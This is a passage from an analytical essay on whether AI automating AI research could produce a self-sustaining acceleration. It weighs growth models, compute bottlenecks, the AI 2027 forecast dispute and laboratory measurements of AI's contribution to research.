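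A finite total can therefore be enormous. A ceiling on a self-improvement loop does not by itself mean that the loop will have small effects, though it does end the acceleration.

Any estimate of how far away the ceiling is rests on a series of guesses. Forethought estimates that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ calculations in a lifetime of learning. If the first AI system that can automate AI research takes 10²⁸ calculations to train, its training is 10,000 times less efficient than a person's. Allowing for uncertainty, Forethought puts the gap at between 100 and 1 million times.

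It then asks how far human learning falls short of the best possible learning:

| Possible improvement | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| More to learn from than one lifetime provides | 10x to 100,000x |
| Studying only what matters for the job | 3x to 10x |
| Better teaching material | 3x to 300x |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3x to 100x |
| Combining the traits of the ablest people | 3x to 10x |
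| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3x to 30x |
| Better communication between minds | 3x to 10x |

Together these come to between 4 and 14 factors of ten. Forethought lowers the top of the range to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives the total of 6 to 16 factors of ten.

Almost everything in the table changes what a system learns from or how it learns, and none of it resembles a kernel that does the same calculations faster. The headroom that makes the objection so strong therefore comes mainly from new learning methods and better data, and constant-factor speedups alone could not account for much of it. Forethought calls the distance to the ceiling a massive uncertainty and notes that the best-documented gain of this kind, in training GPT-2, was a factor of about 100 over three years.

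In the model, the loop weakens gradually because r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software, reaching zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 when software has made only a sixth of its possible doublings, and progress slows from then on. If it starts at 3.6, progress accelerates for the first 72 percent of the doublings. This way of lowering r is itself a guess. Forethought says returns might worsen much sooner, or stay favourable until software is within a factor of ten of its limit.

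Running the model many times with different assumptions gives a probability of about 60 percent that software alone would compress at least three years of recent AI progress into one year, and about 20 percent that it would compress at least ten. "Recent AI progress" includes the effect of more computing power, so three years of it equals six years of software progress. Fitting thirty years into one would take about 30 factors of ten, or a completely different kind of AI.

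These results are conservative in assuming that computing power stops growing, but they may be too high because weaker AI systems would probably find many of the easier improvements before full automation. A variant in which automation arrives gradually still gives a probability of about 60 percent for three years of progress in one year, and raises the probability of ten years of progress in one to about 32 percent. Part of that rise comes from starting earlier, when Forethought assumes that software has more room to improve and that r is higher. Forethought's figures therefore support a large but temporary acceleration, though the inputs are too uncertain for the percentages to be reliable.

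### What capped speedups add to the search

The objection could still hold after kernels can no longer be made faster. By then, the earlier speedups may have made it possible to run many more AI researchers, who may have found new learning methods. The kernels might then have sustained the loop indirectly.

To answer this, split A into two factors. Let M be the efficiency gained from capped speedups, such as better kernels and shorter number formats, and let B be the efficiency gained from new learning methods, so that A = M × B. M starts at 1 and can never pass its ceiling. The chips can now run C × M × B researchers. If they all look for learning methods, which get harder to find as B rises, Jones's equation becomes

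dB/dt = δC^a M^a B^(1+a−b)

M affects only the multiplier. The exponent of B, which decides whether the search accelerates in the long run, is 1 + a − b whether the capped speedups are worth 2x or 1,000x. If learning methods get harder to find so quickly that b is greater than a, no finite M can make the search accelerate in the long run.

The multiplier also grows more slowly than M. If M reaches 1,000 and a is 0.3, a thousand times as many researchers find learning methods only about eight times as fast. Similarly, in the median case of Forethought's August model, AI provides 900 times as much research labour as before, but software progress becomes only eight times as fast.

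Past estimates of r are therefore less favourable to the loop if capped speedups contributed to them. Suppose efficiency doubled 1.2 times for every doubling of research effort, and capped speedups supplied a third of those doublings. Then r for learning methods alone is 0.8, and the loop fades once the speedups run out. Epoch AI's figures for image recognition measure the number of calculations, so they exclude gains from doing the same calculations faster. But Eth and Davidson raise their estimate of r by up to 2x to account for improvements that multiply with better training, and one of their examples is storing numbers with fewer bits, which can go only a little further.

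The same result holds without Jones's equation. Suppose that, without help from speedups, learning methods improve at a rate g(B), which can be any positive function of the methods found so far. It can include the help that better methods give to the search for the next ones. Capped speedups multiply this rate by s:

dB/dt = s × g(B)

The multiplier s can change over time but always lies between 1 and some maximum S. The claim is that B at time t lies between the levels it would have reached unaided at times t and St.

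For the proof, count the laboratory's work in unaided years. In a short period dt, the faster laboratory does s × dt unaided years of work. Over t years these add up to a total T. Since s is never below 1 or above S, T lies between t and St. Let B₀ be the unaided path. After T unaided years of work, the laboratory has reached B₀(T), because B₀(T) starts at the same level as B and always rises at the rate s × g. And since B₀ never falls,

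B₀(t) ≤ B(t) ≤ B₀(St)

The same conclusion follows from a formula in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which adds up the time A needs for each small gain on the way to a given level. A speedup capped at S divides each of those times by at most S. If the total time to pass every level was infinite, it is still infinite, and if it was finite, it is still at least 1/S of its original length.

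The table shows what happens when the speedup is 10x from the start. B begins at 1 and time is in years.

| g(B) | B after a year, unaided | B after a year with a 10x speedup | Long run in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 − B | 1.63 | 2.00 | B never exceeds 2 |
| B^0.5 | 2.25 | 36 | No limit, but growth fades |
| B | 2.72 | 22,026 | Steady growth |
| B^1.2 | 3.05 | no finite value | Singularity |

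The speedup makes a large difference in the last three rows. In the last, it brings the singularity forward from year 5 to the middle of the first year. But each row keeps its long-run pattern, because a capped speedup can only bring forward what g already allows. The singularity in the last row also depends on research cycles becoming arbitrarily short, as Ord's theorem requires, which a real laboratory probably couldn't achieve.

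A rising s can increase the growth rate of B even in a row where that rate would otherwise be steady or falling, but only until s reaches its maximum. In the four-part research cycle, where the maximum is 3.1x, progress that would take ten years unaided would still take at least 3.2 years.

### The same test in Burtsev's model

Burtsev's model, from August 2026, separates pace from amplification in the same way. It measures progress by x, the logarithm of how much more efficient research tasks have become, so adding a fixed amount to x multiplies efficiency by a fixed factor. The speed of progress equals a baseline rate times a term that falls as research gets harder and another that rises as AI helps more. Burtsev calls AI's help the "gain" and the growing difficulty the "hardness", and his R is the gain that reaches the next system, divided by the hardness.

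If x is the logarithm of A and there is no delay, Jones's equation is a special case of this model. The exponent a is the gain, b is the hardness, and R is a/b, which is r. The constants δ and C appear only in the baseline rate. Burtsev and Forethought therefore apply the same test, although they arrive at it differently.

Why this rate doesn't affect the test is clearest for a small improvement. Growing difficulty makes the improvement's effect fade at a speed equal to the pace of research times the hardness. After a delay, AI's help makes the effect grow at a speed equal to the pace of research times the gain. Doubling the pace doubles both speeds. If the gain is smaller than the hardness, the effect fades, and sooner in a faster laboratory.

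Burtsev's scenarios also show that feedback can matter a great deal without amplifying itself. His baseline assumes that, without feedback, AI would take 24 years to get halfway to the frontier of its current research approach. The table shows how long it takes to get halfway and 80 percent of the way there with different gains.

| Gain | Years to halfway | Years to 80 percent | R |
|---|---|---|---|
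| 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | Always below 1 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | Slightly above 1 for a time |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | Above 1 for a time |
| 15 | 4.5 | 4.95 | Above 1 past both points |

In the second row, the loop never amplifies its own gains but still saves 22 years. In the last row, most of the progress happens in a single burst, which ends as the system nears the frontier. Nobody has measured the gains, so they are assumptions, and the 24 years come from surveys of experts who disagree widely. The table is useful for comparing types of growth, but not for predicting dates.

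Burtsev also models laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.8 alone, and each gains another 0.3 from the other's improvements. An advance that both share then produces a return of 1.1, so the pair amplifies gains that neither could amplify alone. In one scenario, laboratories share their work openly and put 20 percent less effort into research than in the reference case. They go from halfway to 80 percent in 2.8 years. Rival blocs that put in 20 percent more effort but share less reach halfway sooner, then take about 4.4 years to reach 80 percent.

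However, Burtsev notes that more computing power can change amplification as well as pace if it lets a larger share of AI's contributions reach the next system. Suppose the gain is 3 and the hardness is 2, but only half of the gain gets through because the laboratory cannot test every idea. R is then 0.75. If faster testing lets 80 percent through, R rises to 1.2, so a capped speedup has moved the loop across the dividing line. This effect is limited because the share can never exceed 100 percent.

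### When a constant factor can start a loop

Faster testing changes the outcome because it alters g instead of only multiplying it. Two other cases break the proof's assumptions more directly.

In the first, knowledge decays. Experienced researchers leave, data goes out of date, and code stops working on new chips. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that multiplying the speed of improvement by a constant usually leaves the type of growth unchanged, but may not if improvement would otherwise stop or reverse somewhere along the way. Decay can cause this because a research speedup affects discovery and not loss. For example, suppose that

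dB/dt = sB^1.2 − 1.1B

where the second term is the knowledge lost each year. B starts at 1.

| Speedup | What happens to B |
|---|---|
| None | Falls to 0.06 after 10 years |
| 1.2x throughout | Passes every finite level after 11.3 years |
| 1.2x for the first 4 years only | Passes every finite level after 18.5 years |

Without the speedup, the laboratory loses knowledge faster than it gains it, but a speedup of only 1.2x is enough to reverse this. Once B exceeds 1.61, discovery outpaces decay even without the speedup, so the laboratory would continue to accelerate if the speedup were removed. The speedup starts the loop, but the exponent of 1.2 sustains it. If the exponent were 0.5, the same speedup would only raise the level at which B settles from 0.83 to 1.19.

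This case probably matters little to leading AI laboratories today. AI software efficiency has risen quickly for years, so discovery must already be well ahead of decay.

The second case is more plausible. Some experiments may be impossible below a certain scale, however much time the laboratory has. The unaided g is then zero, and the proof fails because the speedup lets the laboratory do something it could never have done unaided. Growing budgets have made larger experiments possible in the past, and efficiency gains can do the same on fixed hardware. Forethought gives the example of better algorithms that let every researcher with a laptop train a system the size of GPT-3 and so run experiments at that scale.

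Suppose a laboratory has run out of ideas it can test. Finding the next learning method takes an experiment 3 times as large as it can run, and the three methods after that take experiments 9, 27 and 81 times as large. A 2x speedup is too small for even the first experiment. A 4x speedup, perhaps from better kernels and a shorter number format, is enough. If the first method also cuts the compute needed for experiments to a third, the laboratory can run experiments 12 times as large as it originally could, which is enough to find the second. If the second and third methods each save as much again, that rises to 36 times and then 108 times, enough to find the third and fourth.

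The 4x speedup has started a chain of discoveries that would not have begun without it, but it cannot sustain the chain because it gets the laboratory only to the first threshold. If each new method only halved the cost of experiments, the laboratory would reach 8 times its original scale and stop just short of the second threshold.

Such thresholds may be less strict in practice. According to Forethought, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from training runs that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. If small experiments usually show what large ones would, a laboratory will seldom need a speedup to discover a method, and extra speed will only help it discover the method sooner.

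## Compute, money and measured feedback at AI laboratories

A laboratory that can run a million AI researchers still has a limited number of chips for testing their ideas. Extra researchers keep speeding up the search for better methods if careful thinking can replace experiments, but otherwise they end up waiting for chips.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

Economists describe how well one input replaces another with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use one to combine K, the computing power available for experiments, with L, the labour of people and AI systems:

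research effort = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on computing power, and σ measures how easily computing power and labour can replace each other. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of chips. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and each is of little use without the other. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

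In this table, K stays at 1 and γ is 0.5.

| Labour | Research effort when σ = 0.5 | When σ = 1 | When σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 32 | 266 |
| Endless | 2 | No limit | No limit |

If computing power and AI labour are complements, even unlimited AI labour only doubles the original research effort. When the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, the formula matches the one for a growth spurt, apart from a constant, with computing power as the part that AI doesn't improve.

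This changes the condition for acceleration in Jones's equation, where a measures how much extra research effort helps and b how quickly ideas get harder to find. If σ is above 1, the loop still accelerates when a is greater than b. If σ is below 1, research effort stops growing, so the loop accelerates only if b is negative, meaning each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

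### One set of companies, two estimates

Companies' responses to price changes give some evidence about σ. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing power, a cost-minimizing company should increase its computing power per employee by σ percent. Whitfill and Wu looked for this response in 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took staff numbers from a business database, wages from company accounts and job postings, and computing prices from chip rental rates.

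Their main estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes computing power and labour strong substitutes. When they counted experiments instead of raw computing power, assuming that a useful experiment has to be nearly as big as the training run of a leading model, the estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

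The estimates differ because leading models grew so quickly. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it, as they would if it could replace labour. But the cost of an experiment at the scale of the latest models rose faster than wages, and companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if they could not use labour instead.

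The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they used a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10 percent. Using the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio stayed constant, because the method uses only changes, but it could badly distort the second estimate if the true ratio changed. The first estimate is also uncertain, because it fell from above 1 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices another way.

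Researchers can also learn from experiments smaller than a full training run. If an experiment a thousandth of the size is just as informative, the same chips can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu show that a constant-factor speedup of this kind doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. It raises the limit on research effort a thousandfold but doesn't remove it. To remove the limit, AI systems would have to keep finding ways to learn more from each calculation.

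### The dispute over AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, assumes that AI will make AI research hundreds of times as fast. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law*, a post on LessWrong, collects the forecast's median estimates:

| Milestone | Speedup to AI research | Years from here to the next milestone without AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5x | 3.4 |
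| Superhuman AI researcher | 25x | 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250x | 95 |
| Superintelligence in every field | 2,000x | |

If each stage ran at the speedup in its row, about 117 years of work would take 22 months.

By Amdahl's law, a 250x speedup is possible only if the work that AI can't speed up took less than 0.4 percent of the original time. For 2,000x, the limit is 0.05 percent. According to the post, AI research involves more than experiments, including cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking safety, and some of this work will be hard to automate.

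Kokotajlo and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They imagined an AI system that is very good at choosing experiments but doesn't help carry them out. Even if carrying them out took half the researchers' time, better choices could more than double the pace of progress. In the imaginary laboratory, this system raises the 10 percent gain from each cycle instead of shortening the cycle, so the premise that speedups change only the pace of research doesn't hold. The post replies that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill, which AI will probably acquire late, and that good choices can't compensate for every slow step.

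In the comments, defenders of the forecast said that a "superhuman AI researcher" must match the best people at nearly every task in AI research, including any that would otherwise be a bottleneck. The post's author accepted that the objection had rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. Under that definition, Amdahl's law no longer limits the speedup after a milestone, but the milestone is harder to reach because developers must bring AI up to standard on the last bottleneck task before they get the full benefit.

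Limited computing power is a separate obstacle, but defenders of the forecast expect capable systems to overcome it by using computing power more efficiently. One commenter guessed that the best employee of an AI company gets ten times as much out of the same computing power as the median employee. An AI system that exceeded the best employee by twice that gap would get 100 times as much as that employee. This extrapolates far beyond any researcher who has ever lived, though the commenter saw no sign of the gains slowing within the human range.

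Another argument for large speedups appeals to symmetry, but it works only if thinking can replace experiments to a large extent, which Whitfill and Wu could not establish. Its proponents start with a company that has OpenAI's chips but whose researchers think and write code at a hundredth of the usual speed. That company would surely make much slower progress, so they infer that researchers who think 100 times faster should make much faster progress. But in the CES function with σ at 0.5, a hundredth of the labour makes research about 50 times slower, while 100 times the labour makes it only about twice as fast.

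### Efficiency and the range of tasks

Tadepalli (27 October 2026) models research as many tasks that complement one another. AI can perform some, and people have to do the rest. "Capability" is the share of tasks that AI can perform, and "efficiency" is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

Neither is enough alone. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace, however many AI researchers the chips can run. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks, and the number of AI researchers doesn't grow. For lasting acceleration on fixed hardware, both of these returns must exceed 1:

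efficiency return = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability return = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

In this formula, σ measures how easily research tasks can substitute for one another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. Efficiency has grown by about 2.5x a year and research staff by about 2.4x, which gives an efficiency return of 1.07.

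The estimate of the capability return relies on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50 percent success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled every 131 days. Tadepalli uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. The return is 3.45 after excluding the part of the trend that came from more computing power.

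The inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of the draws. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges span the published evidence. A more robust result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of the draws. The outcome depends most on the rate of efficiency progress. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest progress led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

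With an efficiency return of 1.07, if capped speedups supplied more than about 7 percent of the gains, the return without them would be below 1. Tadepalli's main source infers efficiency from the falling price of using AI models, after adjusting for better hardware, and those prices probably reflect improved kernels and shorter number formats as well as better models. The model also omits the computing power that experiments need, so a shortage of it could still stop a loop that passes both tests.

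### Using money to buy more chips

These calculations all assume that the laboratory buys no more chips. It could buy more with the savings from its speedups, but a cap on the speedups also limits those savings.

Revenue has no such ceiling. Better AI systems earn more, the company spends the money on chips and data, and these produce better systems. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop doesn't pass through algorithms at all. If companies invest in proportion to their revenue, it can sustain acceleration on its own when

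y × (c + d) > 1

Here y is the percentage by which revenue rises when AI becomes 1 percent more capable, and c and d are the percentages by which capability rises when training compute and data, respectively, grow by 1 percent. Growth in the number of chips could keep the loop accelerating even after every kernel had reached its ceiling.

Davidson and colleagues use a network to combine economic feedback with feedback between research fields. Growth in this network becomes explosive if the combined strength of all the links outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

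A made-up example with two parts, software and computing power, shows how weak loops can add up to a strong one:

| | When software improves by 1% | When computing power grows by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Software improvement speeds up by | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Growth in computing power speeds up by | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Without the links between them, neither part could sustain acceleration, because 0.7 and 0.5 are both below 1. Suppose software improves by 1 percent and computing power grows by 0.72 percent. Software improvement then speeds up by 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.72 = 1.06 percent, and growth in computing power speeds up by 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.76 percent. Both figures are about 6 percent larger than the increases that caused them, so the two accelerate together. The combined strength, about 1.06, is the dominant eigenvalue of the table, and Davidson and colleagues' condition is that it exceeds 1.

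In one simulation, a six-year path to a singularity still holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. But the simulation assumes fully automated software research, which no laboratory has reported.

The money loop already operates at AI companies, but nobody knows how strong it is. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that the companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. But investors fund most of the companies' spending, so that spending depends on what investors expect AI to earn later. Evidence from the wider economy is weaker. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, respondents expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. Building data centres also takes time and public consent. In the United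 States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### How much must one point be worth?

Cunningham and colleagues leave the money loop out of their calibration because they expect it to be slower. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration has three factors:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

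Algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled each year, according to a 2024 estimate, and so did the numbers of staff and chips. That makes the return to research, r, about 1.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score across many benchmarks. Across past models, the score rose by about 6.5 points each time training compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.72), or about 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that doubling efficiency also adds about 4.5 points.

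Almost no evidence exists for the remaining factor, so they calculate how large it would have to be. With r at 1, efficiency doubles only if research effort doubles. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points to the index, so the loop can sustain itself only if a 4.5-point gain is enough to double research effort again. On the logarithmic scale economists use, a doubling counts as 69 percent, so each point would have to raise research effort by about 15 percent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15 percent.

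To see whether AI has come close to this, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points less. Anthropic released the older model in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a survey for the April 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about 4x as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 percent per point. Applying the same method to other figures gives the following:

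| Speedup to research over 16 points | Gain per point | Product of the three factors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4x, the low end of METR's survey of technical workers | 2% | 0.14 |
| 2x, the high end of that survey | 4% | 0.28 |
| 4x, reported by Anthropic's staff | 9% | 0.56 |
| 11.7x, the break-even point | 15% | 1.00 |

Cunningham and colleagues think 4x is very likely an overestimate. People tend to misjudge their own productivity, and staff time is only one input to research, so speeding up people's work doesn't speed up research as a whole by the same factor.

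### What could overturn the calibration

The result depends heavily on r. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when it includes improvements made after the main training run. If research effort still triples each year, r is about 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7 percent per point, and the reported 4x speedup is enough to pass it. But research effort may now be growing much faster than that. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If efficiency growth hasn't sped up to match, r is now below 1.

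An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If the whole 4x speedup had come in the last eight points, the product over those points would have been about 1.1, just above the dividing line.

The figure of 6.5 could be too high for a loop on fixed hardware, because it rests on the assumption that better algorithms and more computing power are interchangeable. The history of the transformer suggests they aren't, since the largest algorithmic gains depended on growing budgets.

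Spending gives another way to estimate the missing factor. Older research on the trade-off between better models and more computation implies that one point on the index is equivalent to running about 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. How much this adds to total research effort depends on the share of the research budget spent on running them. With a response of 6.5 and r at 1, the loop could sustain itself at the 30 percent end of the range only if that share were at least about half. At the 15 percent end, even spending the entire budget on AI researchers would fall just short. Laboratories don't publish the share, which would be one of the most useful figures they could release.

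In a note on the paper, METR researchers Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say they see no overwhelming evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks and cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

### What laboratories have measured

Most figures on how much AI contributes to AI research come from the companies that sell it, and they measure different things:

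| Measure | Who measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research that Claude "leads" | Anthropic, using its own models as raters | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
| Code merged per engineer per day | Anthropic | About 8x from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 |
| Staff's estimates of their own productivity | Anthropic | About 4x |
| Technical workers' estimates of AI's effect | METR | 1.4x to 2x |
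| Research decisions where Claude did better than people | Anthropic | 64% in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models |

The amount of merged code rose about twice as much as staff estimated their productivity had risen. Writing code is one step in research, and when it takes less effort, engineers may write code they would not have bothered with before.

The 26 percent figure is harder to interpret. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic sorted its model development work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had automated it. The company published only totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings or see which tasks remain. Claude "leads" a task when it does the work under human supervision. If the tasks Claude leads had taken no time, Amdahl's law would put the speedup at only 1.35x, although Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead. The rise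 from under 1 percent in six months matters more to a forecast than the level, because each newly automated task makes the time saved on the others more valuable.

AI systems' scores on tests of separate research skills have also risen quickly. In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Jack Clark cited a benchmark in which AI systems reproduce the results of published papers. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5 percent in September 2024 to 95.5 percent in December 2025. AI systems did less well at the later stages of training. When they had to improve small models for particular tests, the best scored 25 to 28 percent, compared with 51 percent for the versions the models' own developers made.

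Clark estimated a more than 60 percent chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will be able to build its own successor without people. He doesn't think AI can yet invent radically new ideas, but he argues that it may not need to. He says the field advances mostly when researchers enlarge a working system and fix what breaks, and that ideas like the transformer come along only occasionally.

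If he is right, AI could take over most of AI research without being able to find new learning methods. But making systems bigger requires more computing power, so a feedback loop that relied on it would depend on revenue or investors to keep paying for chips. On fixed hardware, the loop could only speed up the methods it already had.
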